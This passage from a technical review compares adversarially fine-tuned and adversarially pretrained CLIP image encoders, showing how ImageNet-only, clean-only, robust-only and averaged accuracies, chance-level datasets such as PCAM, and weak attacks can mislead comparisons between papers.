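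How far the encoder drifts is a poor predictor of how much accuracy it loses. AGFT drifts further than TeCoA but keeps 7 points more clean accuracy, and FARE drifts less than TRAG but scores lower. This supports the claim that the direction of drift matters. It is less certain how much TRAG's particular choice of directions adds. When Cui and colleagues put plain feature matching into the same training procedure, it reached 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust accuracy over all 16 datasets, compared with 59.6% and 35.1% for TRAG. Randomly reassigning the penalty matrices among the class names gave 58.8% and 34.8%. Differences of under a point could come from chance variation between training runs. Most of the improvement over TeCoA seems to come from keeping the encoder near the original, rather than from TRAG's choice of directions.

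The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly TRAG does so. When Cui and colleagues raised only $\lambda$, clean accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell.

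## What does each accuracy hide when it is reported alone?

In 2024, Schlarmann and colleagues compared the original CLIP (ViT-L/14) with four defended versions of it, two from TeCoA and two from FARE. The number after a method's name is the strength of the attacks used in training, in 255ths, so FARE-4 was trained against attacks at 4/255. All four defended versions were trained on ImageNet, and the other 13 datasets were held out. The evaluation used two forms of the APGD attack, with 100 iterations each.

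| Encoder | ImageNet clean | Held-out clean | ImageNet at 2/255 | Held-out at 2/255 | ImageNet at 4/255 | Held-out at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 80.2% | 60.0% | 62.3% | 43.6% | 37.3% | 27.0% |
| FARE-2 | 74.2% | 67.0% | 46.1% | 43.1% | 16.6% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA-4 | 75.2% | 54.2% | 60.6% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE-4 | 70.4% | 61.1% | 52.4% | 45.9% | 33.3% | 32.4% |

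Every encoder except FARE-2 comes first in at least one column, and FARE-2 has the best held-out clean accuracy of the four defences. Someone who wanted to promote any one of them could find a column for it. (The 13 values behind the original CLIP's 73.1% actually average 72.9%, so that row contains a small error.)

### ImageNet accuracy alone

TeCoA-2 has higher clean accuracy on ImageNet but loses 13.1 points on the held-out datasets. Robust accuracy on ImageNet is also misleading when reported alone. At 2/255, TeCoA-2 leads FARE-2 by 16.2 points on ImageNet but by only 0.5 points on the held-out datasets. TeCoA trains on ImageNet's labels and FARE doesn't, so most of TeCoA-2's lead is specific to ImageNet.

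The same thing can happen with two versions of one method. Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA on the smaller ViT-B/32 with their own settings and compared it with the encoder that Mao and colleagues had published. On ImageNet, the retrained encoder had higher clean accuracy (70.3% vs. 54.6%) and higher robust accuracy at 1/255 (53.2% vs. 35.8%). On the held-out datasets, its clean accuracy was only 2.8 points higher, and both encoders had 38.2% robust accuracy at 1/255. A researcher who chose training settings by ImageNet score would have thought the new settings made the encoder much more robust.

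The ranking of two models can even reverse between ImageNet and held-out datasets. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports results at 4/255 for FARE and TGA-ZSR, a method related to TeCoA that adds a loss based on text-guided attention. TGA-ZSR scored higher on ImageNet (31.1% against 20.0% for FARE), but FARE had the higher average on 16 held-out datasets (22.4% against 10.3%).

### Robust accuracy alone

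TeCoA-2 and FARE-2 are practically level on the held-out datasets at 2/255, but FARE-2 gets 70 more of every 1,000 unaltered images right.

TeCoA-2 and FARE-2 have nearly the same robust accuracy (43.6% and 43.1%), but FARE-2 has higher clean accuracy (67.0% versus 60.0%) and loses more of its correct answers under attack. Robust accuracy is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that survive the attack. That share is about 73% for TeCoA-2 and 64% for FARE-2. Reporting only this share, or only the drop in accuracy under attack, would make TeCoA-2 look clearly better.

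In each of three later papers that also compare TeCoA and FARE after training on ImageNet, the two methods have nearly the same robust accuracy but very different clean accuracy. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* used AutoAttack on the mid-sized ViT-B/16. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues) used 20-step PGD on ViT-B/32, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 100-step PGD on the same model.

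| Source | Budget | Held-out clean: TeCoA, FARE | Held-out robust: TeCoA, FARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | 2/255 | 60.0%, 67.0% | 43.6%, 43.1% |
| *Quality Text, Robust Vision* | 4/255 | 43.3%, 50.3% | 21.8%, 22.4% |
| Dong and colleagues | 1/255 | 52.2%, 59.8% | 38.7%, 38.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1/255 | 53.6%, 58.5% | 32.2%, 32.0% |

The last two rows differ slightly from the published averages because the table leaves out ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet. Dong and colleagues include ImageNet, which widens TeCoA's lead in robust accuracy from 0.2 points to 1.0. Zhang and colleagues leave out ImageNet but count Tiny-ImageNet as a new dataset, although its 200 classes all come from ImageNet.

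Robust accuracy at a single budget can also hide a difference between encoders that appears at a larger one. At 4/255, twice their training budget, FARE-2 falls to 20.5% and TeCoA-2 only to 27.0%. The difference is largest on Oxford Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds, where the two encoders score 68.3% and 69.7% at 2/255 but 27.9% and 50.3% at 4/255. Schlarmann and colleagues' ViT-B/32 encoders, trained at 1/255, follow the same pattern. On the held-out datasets, FARE and TeCoA score 38.0% and 38.2% at 1/255, 20.1% and 26.6% at 2/255, and 2.9% and 9.6% at 4/255.

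This may not be a general property of FARE. Dong and colleagues also tested up to 4/255, and their TeCoA and FARE encoders stayed within 1.4 points of each other at every budget. Their PMG-AFT encoder did change places with TeCoA, leading by 39.7% to 38.9% at the training budget of 1/255 but trailing at every larger budget they tested, with 6.6% to TeCoA's 8.4% at 4/255.

### Clean accuracy alone

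The original CLIP has the highest held-out clean accuracy of the encoders in Schlarmann and colleagues' comparison, but it gets nothing right under attack. Nobody would pick it as a defence, but someone comparing two defended encoders by clean accuracy alone could easily pick the less robust one. FARE-2 scores 5.9 points higher than FARE-4 on clean images but 11.9 points lower under attack at 4/255.

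Zhang and colleagues' main experiment is a more extreme case. They fine-tuned ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet and tested it on 15 other datasets, with attacks at 1/255. FARE had the highest clean average of all the methods, 58.7%, and the lowest robust average of all the defences, 17.9%. TeCoA scored 43.1% and 26.0%. An encoder that stays very close to the original CLIP keeps its accuracy and also its weakness, and clean accuracy cannot distinguish this from a successful defence. (Zhang and colleagues trained with two PGD steps where Schlarmann and colleagues used ten, so their FARE encoder may not be FARE at its best.)

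### EuroSAT: a large loss inside a moderate average

FARE-4's held-out clean average is 12.0 points below the original CLIP's, but hardly any individual dataset shows a drop of about that size. Accuracy rises from 83.3% to 84.7% on Caltech-101 and falls by only 2.9 points on ImageNet-Sketch. On EuroSAT, which sorts satellite images into ten land-use classes, it falls from 62.6% to 18.3%. Random guessing would get about 10%.

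| Encoder | EuroSAT clean | EuroSAT at 2/255 | EuroSAT at 4/255 | PCAM clean | PCAM at 2/255 | PCAM at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA-2 | 26.1% | 12.8% | 7.7% | 49.9% | 40.0% | 16.0% |
| FARE-2 | 25.4% | 6.2% | 0.5% | 50.0% | 41.9% | 17.2% |
| TeCoA-4 | 22.5% | 8.0% | 6.6% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 44.0% |
| FARE-4 | 18.3% | 12.8% | 11.1% | 50.0% | 50.2% | 50.2% |

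FARE-4 leads TeCoA-4 by 6.9 points in the clean average but trails it by 4.2 points on EuroSAT. The choice between them hardly matters for satellite images, because none of the four encoders works well on them.

Average robust accuracy hides just as much variation across datasets. FARE-4's 32.4% average at 4/255 includes 74.4% on STL-10, a set of ten everyday classes, and 2.6% on FGVC Aircraft, a set of aircraft models. STL-10, Caltech-101 and Oxford Pets together account for nearly half of the summed accuracy. The average is a poor guide for tasks much harder or easier than these.

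### PCAM: robustness without recognition

PCAM, the tissue-image dataset, has two classes of about equal size, so random guessing scores about 50%. The original CLIP scores 52.0% and the defended encoders score 49.9% or 50.0%. None of them can do the task, yet FARE-4's robust accuracy at 4/255 is 50.2% on PCAM, its fourth-highest on any dataset.

FARE-4 probably gives nearly every PCAM image the same label, and *Quality Text, Robust Vision* contains further evidence that defended encoders do this. Its PMG-AFT and FARE encoders on ViT-B/16 and its TeCoA and FARE encoders on ViT-L/14 all have 48.0% clean accuracy on PCAM. Such a match would be unlikely if the encoders' labels varied from image to image, but it would occur if all four gave every image the same label and 48.0% of the images had that label.

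FARE-4's small lead at 4/255 comes almost entirely from PCAM. Its 13 held-out accuracies add up to 421.9 and TeCoA-4's to 415.0. Without PCAM the averages are

$$\text{FARE-4: }\frac{421.9-50.2}{12}=31.0,\qquad \text{TeCoA-4: }\frac{415.0-44.0}{12}=30.9.$$

Without PCAM, the lead at 4/255 shrinks from 0.5 points to 0.1. Even the 0.5-point lead is weak evidence, because each average is based on 1,000 images per dataset and has a standard error of about 0.4 points. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch favour TeCoA because they contain ImageNet's own classes in other styles. Dropping these two as well gives FARE-4 30.0% and TeCoA-4 29.5%. The two encoders are therefore best treated as level at 4/255. At 2/255, FARE-4's lead is real and hardly changes when PCAM is dropped. It is 3.6 points with PCAM and 3.7 without.

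The PCAM result also determines which method scores higher in several comparisons in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, all at 4/255. The paper's method, QT-AFT, adds detailed image captions to FARE's training.

| Encoders compared | Robust average with PCAM | Without PCAM |
|---|---|---|
| FARE, TeCoA (ViT-B/16) | 22.4%, 21.8% | 20.7%, 21.8% |
| PMG-AFT, TeCoA (ViT-B/16) | 23.6%, 21.8% | 21.9%, 21.8% |
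| QT-AFT, FARE (ViT-L/14) | 24.7%, 25.5% | 24.3%, 23.5% |

The last row is the most perverse. On ViT-L/14, QT-AFT is the only one of the three defences that beats chance on unaltered PCAM images, with 60.7%. Because its answers depend on the image, an attack can change them, and its accuracy drops to 28.4%, while FARE's stays at 48.0%. QT-AFT therefore has the lowest average because it learned something about the task, when it would otherwise have the highest.

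### Correcting an average for chance

Leaving out PCAM is a blunt remedy, and a reader may suspect that someone chose the dataset to suit the argument. A correction that treats all datasets alike is easier to defend. Let $a$ be the accuracy on a dataset and $c$ the accuracy from always answering with the commonest class, which is $1/K$ for $K$ equally common classes. The corrected accuracy is

$$\tilde a=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{a-c}{1-c}\right).$$

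Chance-corrected accuracy is 0 for a constant answer and 1 for a perfect classifier. On unaltered EuroSAT images, the correction lowers the original CLIP's accuracy from 62.6% to 58% and FARE-4's from 18.3% to 9%. FARE-4 therefore keeps about a sixth of CLIP's above-chance accuracy, compared with nearly a third of its raw accuracy.

The correction needs a lower limit of 0 because an attack can push accuracy far below chance. Without the limit, TeCoA-2's 16.0% on PCAM at 4/255 would count as −68% and FARE-4's 50.2% as roughly zero, so the constant answer would still score much higher. With the limit, both scores are about zero, which is fair because neither encoder could do the task before the attack.

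After correcting for chance, TeCoA-4 averages 26.7% and FARE-4 averages 26.5% at 4/255 across all 13 held-out datasets, so they are again level. The datasets have between 2 and 1,000 classes each, and most of the effect comes from those with two or ten. The correction changes little with 100 classes, because chance accuracy is then only 1%.

Comparing clean accuracy with chance is also a useful check. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* reports that TGA-ZSR classifies 0.2% of unaltered EuroSAT images correctly, although giving the same answer every time would get around 10%. It also reports 15.1% on Caltech-101 but 83.9% on the similar Caltech-256. Zhang and colleagues, who also trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet, measured 39.5% on EuroSAT and 81.7% on Caltech-101. The low figures are probably a mistake, such as class names in the wrong order. They affect which method has the best clean average. QT-AFT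 leads TGA-ZSR by 51.6% to 51.1%, but TGA-ZSR would average 51.7% if it had matched chance on EuroSAT. TGA-ZSR's robustness is poor even without EuroSAT and Caltech-101, averaging only 11.0% under attack on the remaining datasets.

### The smallest sufficient set of numbers

Four numbers per encoder prevent all of these misreadings, provided that the original CLIP gets a row of its own and the averages leave out datasets on which it is at or near chance:

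- held-out clean accuracy, which reveals the cost that ImageNet accuracy or robust accuracy alone conceals;
- held-out robust accuracy at the training budget, which exposes an encoder that is merely accurate;
- held-out robust accuracy at a larger budget, which exposes one that fails just beyond its training;
- the largest loss of clean accuracy on any one held-out dataset, which an average can bury.

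The four accuracy figures for Schlarmann and colleagues' encoders exclude ImageNet and PCAM. The encoders trained at 4/255 are tested at 2/255 and 4/255, neither of which exceeds the training budget, so a complete report would also need a test at a larger budget, such as 8/255.

| Encoder | Held-out clean | Held-out at 2/255 | Held-out at 4/255 | Largest clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
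| TeCoA-2 | 60.8% | 43.9% | 27.9% | 36.5 points (EuroSAT) |
| FARE-2 | 68.5% | 43.2% | 20.7% | 37.2 points (EuroSAT) |
| TeCoA-4 | 54.6% | 41.8% | 30.9% | 40.8 points (Flowers102) |
| FARE-4 | 62.1% | 45.5% | 31.0% | 44.3 points (EuroSAT) |

FARE-4 matches or beats both TeCoA encoders on all three averages, which a reader would not expect from any of the ImageNet columns. Its clean accuracy is 6.4 points lower than FARE-2's, but its robust accuracy at 4/255 is 10.3 points higher.

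## Does adversarial training from the start remove the loss?

The defences compared so far briefly fine-tune a finished CLIP. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead include the attacks in CLIP's training from the start. Their encoder, Delta-CLIP (ΔCLIP in the paper), is far more robust than TeCoA-4 or FARE-4 and about as accurate on unaltered images as OpenAI's CLIP, which they describe as "little-to-no cost in clean data performance". But Delta-CLIP is also larger and was trained on better data, and ordinary models of its size are clearly more accurate. Adversarial pretraining seems to reduce the accuracy loss without removing it.

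### How Delta-CLIP was trained

CLIP learns by matching images with captions, and Delta-CLIP does the same with attacked images. For a batch of images $x_i$ with captions $t_i$, training solves

$$\min_\phi\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\sum_i\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau c_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{\tau c_{ik}}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau c_{ii}}}{\sum_k e^{\tau c_{ki}}}\right],\qquad c_{ij}=\cos(\phi(x_i+\delta_i),\psi(t_j)).$$

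The first term is small if each attacked image is closest to its own caption, and the second if each caption is closest to its own image. As in TeCoA, PGD finds the changes $\delta_i$ and the optimiser adjusts only the image encoder $\phi$. But here the texts change with every batch, so an encoder that confused day with night would eventually have a higher loss.

The images come from DataComp-1B, a filtered collection of about 1.3 billion image-text pairs from the web. Half of the captions are the original web text, and a vision-language model generated the other half. Wang, Xie and colleagues also added a captioning loss because early experiments suggested that it helped both clean accuracy and robustness. They trained the text encoder on clean data beforehand and then froze it, so only the image encoder was trained adversarially from the start.

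Training ran in three stages, with small images first to save computation:

| Stage | Image size | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

Delta-CLIP was trained on 5.76 billion attacked images, counting repeats. That is more than 2,000 times the roughly 2.5 million in two passes over ImageNet, a typical length for fine-tuning. Its encoder is a ViT-H/14, which has roughly twice as many weights as the ViT-L/14 in TeCoA-4 and FARE-4. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

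*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) had already trained image classifiers adversarially at this scale, on DataComp-1B. It raised the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$ attacks by 11.4 points.

### The joint results

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested Delta-CLIP on ImageNet, five related datasets and nine others, including Stanford Cars, CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT. The five related datasets are ImageNet-V2 (new photographs of the same classes), ImageNet-A (photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong), ImageNet-R (renditions such as paintings and toys), ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet (household objects in unusual positions). OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP trained on public data. The table averages the published figures within each group of datasets.

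| Encoder | ImageNet: clean, 4/255 | Five relatives: clean, 4/255 | Nine others: clean, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP (L/14, 336 pixels) | 76.6%, 0% | 74.0%, 0% | 72.7%, 0% |
| OpenCLIP (L/14) | 72.8%, – | 63.3%, – | 73.4%, – |
| TeCoA-4 (L/14) | 74.9%, 42.5% | 50.4%, 24.6% | 47.8%, 23.3% |
| FARE-4 (L/14) | 70.8%, 35.4% | 53.3%, 21.4% | 56.6%, 23.8% |
| Delta-CLIP (H/14, 336 pixels) | 74.8%, 60.0% | 67.1%, 50.6% | 73.0%, 56.3% |

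Delta-CLIP never trained on ImageNet's labels, so its ImageNet results are also zero-shot. It still leads TeCoA-4 under attack, by 17.5 points on ImageNet and by 26 to 33 points on the two groups of datasets new to both encoders.

Among the ImageNet variants, the fine-tuned encoders lose the most accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. On ImageNet-A, the original ViT-L/14 scores 70.8%, TeCoA-4 19.8% and FARE-4 23.7%. On ObjectNet, the original scores 68.9%, TeCoA-4 39.6% and FARE-4 43.9%. Delta-CLIP scores 46.1% on ImageNet-A and 63.3% on ObjectNet.

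The gain is largest on Stanford Cars. Delta-CLIP classifies 91.7% of the unaltered images correctly and 88.0% under attack, compared with 63.8% and 12.7% for FARE-4. Delta-CLIP's accuracy under attack is therefore 24 points higher than FARE-4's accuracy on unaltered images. I find it a little surprising that Delta-CLIP loses so little accuracy on car models when its accuracy on CIFAR-10's ten everyday classes falls from 95.1% to 68.0%. CIFAR-10's tiny images may explain part of the difference, but a second, different attack on the car images would be worth running.

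The result is reversed on EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images. Delta-CLIP's clean accuracy there is 37.8%, compared with 61.4% for OpenAI's CLIP. Under attack, it scores 5.0%, which is lower than FARE-4's 11.1% and lower than always giving the same answer would score. The average over the nine datasets doesn't show this because large gains on cars and aircraft offset it.

Clean accuracy covers every image in a dataset, but robust accuracy covers only 1,000 random ones, so each robust accuracy has a standard error of up to 1.6 points. This error is far too small to affect the comparison on Stanford Cars. On EuroSAT, Delta-CLIP scores 1.5 points below TeCoA-4, which could be chance, but its gap to FARE-4 is too large to be chance.

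The classification tests used the same two forms of APGD as Schlarmann and colleagues, with a budget of 4/255 throughout. Delta-CLIP's last training stage used 8/255, so these tests don't show how quickly its accuracy falls beyond its training budget.

### The missing baseline

Measuring how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training requires training the same model on the same data without attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues don't report such a model, and its clean accuracy would be the most useful number missing from their paper. They may well have had one, since they pretrained the text encoder on clean data "with the same schedule", which normally produces an image encoder too.

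The nearest published substitute is CLIPA-H/14, an undefended model from *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (Li, Wang and Xie, 2023). It has the same architecture, image source and final image size as Delta-CLIP, and two of the three researchers worked on both. The two papers also report identical clean accuracies for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on ImageNet and its variants, so their test procedures probably match.

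| Dataset | OpenAI CLIP (L/14, 336 pixels) | CLIPA-H/14 | Delta-CLIP | Delta-CLIP minus CLIPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 81.8% | 74.8% | −7.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9% | 75.6% | 66.7% | −8.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5% | 82.7% | 46.1% | −36.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1% | 94.4% | 91.3% | −3.1 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7% | 77.4% | 63.3% | −14.1 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0% | 72.8% | 68.3% | −4.5 |

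Delta-CLIP scores 1.8 points lower than OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet and 7.0 points lower than CLIPA-H/14. The larger model and newer data had raised clean accuracy by 5.2 points, which offset most of the 7.0-point loss.

Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that OpenAI's private training data tends to favour datasets such as ImageNet-A, and OpenCLIP scores only 46.5% on ImageNet-A, similar to Delta-CLIP. But OpenAI's private data can't explain the gap between Delta-CLIP and CLIPA-H/14, which reaches 82.7% with the public DataComp-1B dataset.

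Adversarial pretraining still compares well with adversarial fine-tuning. On the five related datasets, Delta-CLIP's clean accuracy is about 13 points below that of CLIPA-H/14, while the fine-tuned models FARE-4 and TeCoA-4 are 18 and 21 points below the CLIP model they started from. Delta-CLIP also has at least twice the robust accuracy of either fine-tuned model on these datasets.

### What else differs between the two models?

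CLIPA-H/14 is not a perfect match for Delta-CLIP. It processed 13.4 billion images rather than 5.76 billion, used only the original web captions, and had no caption-generating loss. These differences may explain some of the 7-point gap on ImageNet.

The effect of the captions can be estimated separately. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the synthetic captions and tested ordinary CLIP models trained on different mixtures of original and synthetic captions. For a ViT-B/16, replacing half of the original captions with synthetic ones lowered ImageNet accuracy from 69.7% to 67.2%. With a larger text encoder, the same mixture reached 68.5%. If the effect is similar for a ViT-H/14, captions account for perhaps one to three of the seven points lost. The same mixture improved image-caption matching, so the captions may also contribute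 to Delta-CLIP's good results on that task.

The number of training images is harder to correct for, but another model from Li, Tu and colleagues gives a rough lower limit on the accuracy to expect without adversarial training. Their undefended ViT-L/16 scored 74.1% on ImageNet with the original captions and 73.8% with a fifth of them replaced. Its image encoder has about half as many weights as Delta-CLIP's, and it processed 2.7 billion images. An undefended ViT-H/14 trained on 5.76 billion images should score higher than the ViT-L/16, but Delta-CLIP's 74.8% is only 0.7 points above the smaller model's better score.

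Differences in training data and length look too small to explain the gap on ImageNet-A. Li, Wang and Xie list six results for undefended ViT-H/14 models, from three training methods and two data sources. The lowest on ImageNet-A is 59.2%, 13 points above Delta-CLIP. All six also beat Delta-CLIP on ImageNet, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, Delta-CLIP falls within their range.

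The same paper gives EuroSAT results for four of these models, all trained on LAION-2B, another web collection. They score between 64.0% and 72.6%, at least 26 points more than Delta-CLIP. This is weaker evidence because Delta-CLIP was trained on different data, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

CLIPA-H/14 did not have the advantage of more computation either. Delta-CLIP saw fewer than half as many images in training, but every PGD step required its own forward and backward pass through the image encoder. A rough count of the image patches processed in each pass suggests that training Delta-CLIP's image encoder took two to three times as much computation as training CLIPA-H/14's.

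### Does it matter that training starts from scratch?

Delta-CLIP differs from FARE-4 in model size, image size, data, loss function, training length and starting point. Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned encoders overfit severely to ImageNet because ImageNet lacks diversity. If so, fine-tuning on varied web data should avoid much of the loss without training from scratch.

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on a small scale. Their method, AdvFLYP, fine-tunes an already trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on attacked images from one million web image-text pairs, using CLIP's contrastive loss. The methods they compared it with used ImageNet's 1.2 million images. The table gives averages over 14 datasets, none of them ImageNet, under attacks of size 1/255. The last row is for a version with added penalties that keep the encoder's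 features and predictions on attacked images close to those for clean images and to the original CLIP's.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 0.1% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 33.9% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.0% |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with penalties | 55.8% | 37.7% |

Changing the data and the loss recovered 2.9 of the 10.7 points of clean accuracy that TeCoA lost. Xing and colleagues also used a language model to caption ImageNet, then fine-tuned on those captions. This improved robustness over existing methods, but by less than the web data did, so both the varied images and the matching loss seem to help. Adding more web data brought further steady gains.

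Their results on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet suggest that overfitting is not the whole explanation. AdvFLYP with penalties never trained on ImageNet, yet its clean accuracy fell from 29.7% to 13.3% on ImageNet-A and from 33.3% to 22.4% on ObjectNet. PMG-AFT, which did train on ImageNet, fell to 12.3% and 21.5%. Narrow training data is unlikely to be the main cause if an encoder trained on varied data loses almost as much. Delta-CLIP also has a deficit on ImageNet-A. Training on attacked images therefore appears to hurt accuracy on difficult photographs, whatever the data. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, a 2026 audit, similarly found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most tests on naturally difficult inputs.

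Three more training runs would separate the explanations. Training a ViT-H/14 without attacks, but with Delta-CLIP's data, captions and schedule, would show how much the attacks reduce performance. Fine-tuning that model on ImageNet with FARE would show how much of Delta-CLIP's lead comes from its size and data. Fine-tuning it on attacked DataComp-1B images would show whether the attacks are needed from the start of training. The first run is the most valuable, but it would take a lot of compute. Research also continues on fine-tuning, which takes less. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes an already trained CLIP on captioned photographs from COCO, and retrains TeCoA and FARE on the same photographs for a fair comparison.

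The missing baseline matters less to someone who needs a robust encoder now. Delta-CLIP is a better choice than TeCoA-4 or FARE-4 on nearly every dataset in the comparison, with satellite images the clear exception, but its larger network and larger images require four to five times as much computation per image. Someone who doesn't expect attacks would lose 7 points on ImageNet, and far more on difficult photographs, by choosing Delta-CLIP over CLIPA-H/14.

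## When can robust accuracies from different papers be compared?

Robust accuracies from two papers are comparable if both used equally strong attacks, the same perturbation budget and datasets, and equally well-trained baselines. Two papers can describe similar setups and still differ in these respects. Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced PMG-AFT in 2024. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024) and *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (Fu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) later used it as a baseline. All three groups fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet and attacked it with a budget of 1/255 on the same 16 datasets.

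| Source of the PMG-AFT result | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | 55.7% | 32.0% (10 steps) | 17.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | 46.6% | 32.5% (100 steps) | 30.8% |
| Fu and colleagues | 55.2% | 30.0% (10 steps) | 5.6% |

The PGD results look like successful replications, but the AutoAttack results differ by a factor of more than five.

### Undefended CLIP as a gauge of the attack

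The original CLIP has the same weights in every paper, and a strong attack reduces its accuracy to about zero, so any remaining accuracy shows how weak the attack was. With 10-step PGD, CLIP's accuracy was 17.4% in the tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues and in those by Fu and colleagues. With the 100-step PGD that Yu and colleagues used, it was 4.9%. With AutoAttack, it was 1.7% in the first two papers and 0.1% in the third.

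Papers that report using AutoAttack may have run different attacks. Fu and colleagues used only its two APGD attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues also used two, but with the targeted form of the DLR loss, and they call the untargeted form in the original TeCoA paper weaker. The number of iterations also matters. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA with the undefended CLIP produce a chosen sentence, using a budget of 2/255. The attack succeeded 59.3% of the time with 500 iterations and every time with 10,000.

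The 2026 paper's AutoAttack was, if anything, the weaker one on undefended CLIP, so a stronger attack can't explain PMG-AFT's poor result there. The encoders probably differ. Yu and colleagues' encoder has clean accuracy 9 points lower than the others, as expected if training had moved it further from the original CLIP. The gap between 17.9% and 5.6% is harder to explain, because those two encoders have similar clean accuracy and the results for undefended CLIP also match.

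Fu and colleagues compared PMG-AFT with their own method, HPT-GPD, which builds on the observation that an image made to fool one CLIP architecture often fails to fool another. In training, they attack the ViT-B/32 and use an undefended ViT-B/16's predictions as its targets. HPT-GPD scored 57.8% on clean images, 35.2% under PGD and 11.4% under AutoAttack. It leads PMG-AFT by 5 to 6 points under both attacks, so the two methods rank the same either way, but accuracy is much lower under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, which it was trained on, HPT-GPD falls from 61.6% to 19.6% under PGD and to 2.3% under AutoAttack.

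They also report 42.5% accuracy under an "adaptive attack" that uses gradients from both models, and take this as further evidence of robustness. But plain PGD reduced accuracy to 35.2%, so the adaptive attack was weaker. Only the ViT-B/32 makes the final classification, so an attacker gains little by also trying to fool the other model.

### TGA-ZSR: a lead that depends on the attack

Yu and colleagues' method, TGA-ZSR, maps where an image matches its class name by multiplying the features of each image region by the class's text vector. Attacks tend to shift this map to the background or to another object. TGA-ZSR therefore adds two terms to a cross-entropy loss like TeCoA's. One pulls the model's map of the attacked image towards the original CLIP's map of the clean image, and the other pulls the model's map of the clean image towards that same CLIP map. The averages below include Tiny-ImageNet.

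| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Under PGD (100 steps) | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 45.8% | 28.1% | 26.6% |
| FARE | 59.9% | 18.3% | 19.8% |
| PMG-AFT | 46.6% | 32.5% | 30.8% |
| TGA-ZSR | 56.4% | 42.1% | 30.9% |

Under PGD, TGA-ZSR leads FARE by 23.8 points, with clean accuracy only 3.4 points lower, and leads PMG-AFT by 9.6 points. Under AutoAttack, its lead over FARE halves and its lead over PMG-AFT falls to 0.1 points. Without Tiny-ImageNet, PMG-AFT leads 29.9% to 29.6%. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement under AutoAttack is limited.

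The TGA-ZSR row also seems to describe two encoders. For the AutoAttack experiments, Yu and colleagues lowered the weight on the clean-image term from 0.05 to 0.009. Adding that term raised clean accuracy by 6.5 points in their ablation, so the encoder tested with AutoAttack may well have a clean accuracy below 56.4%. The three numbers therefore can't be used together to judge a single model.

In FARE's row, accuracy is higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. If an input counted as robust only when the model was correct under both attacks, the robust accuracy would be at most 18.3%.

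### Averages over several budgets

Most papers state their budget, so a reader can usually avoid comparing 1/255 with 4/255. Averages over budgets are easier to misread. Yu and colleagues report a mean over attacks at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, in which TGA-ZSR leads PMG-AFT by 20.5% to 19.3%. Multiplying these means by three and subtracting the 1/255 results from the table above leaves the two larger budgets, where PMG-AFT averages 12.7% and TGA-ZSR 9.6%. TGA-ZSR's overall lead therefore comes entirely from the budget it trained at. (PCAM alone accounts for about half of the difference at the larger budgets. Without it, PMG-AFT leads by 1.4 points.)

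### How well did the authors train the baseline?

Schlarmann and colleagues retrained TeCoA to check whether their own settings put it at a disadvantage. The retraining took about as much computation as the original training. The table compares the original and retrained TeCoA encoders with FARE. All three use ViT-B/32 and were trained at 1/255.

| Encoder | ImageNet clean | ImageNet at 1/255 | Held-out clean | Held-out at 1/255 |
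|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA, published | 54.6% | 35.8% | 50.3% | 38.2% |
| TeCoA, retrained | 70.3% | 53.2% | 53.1% | 38.2% |
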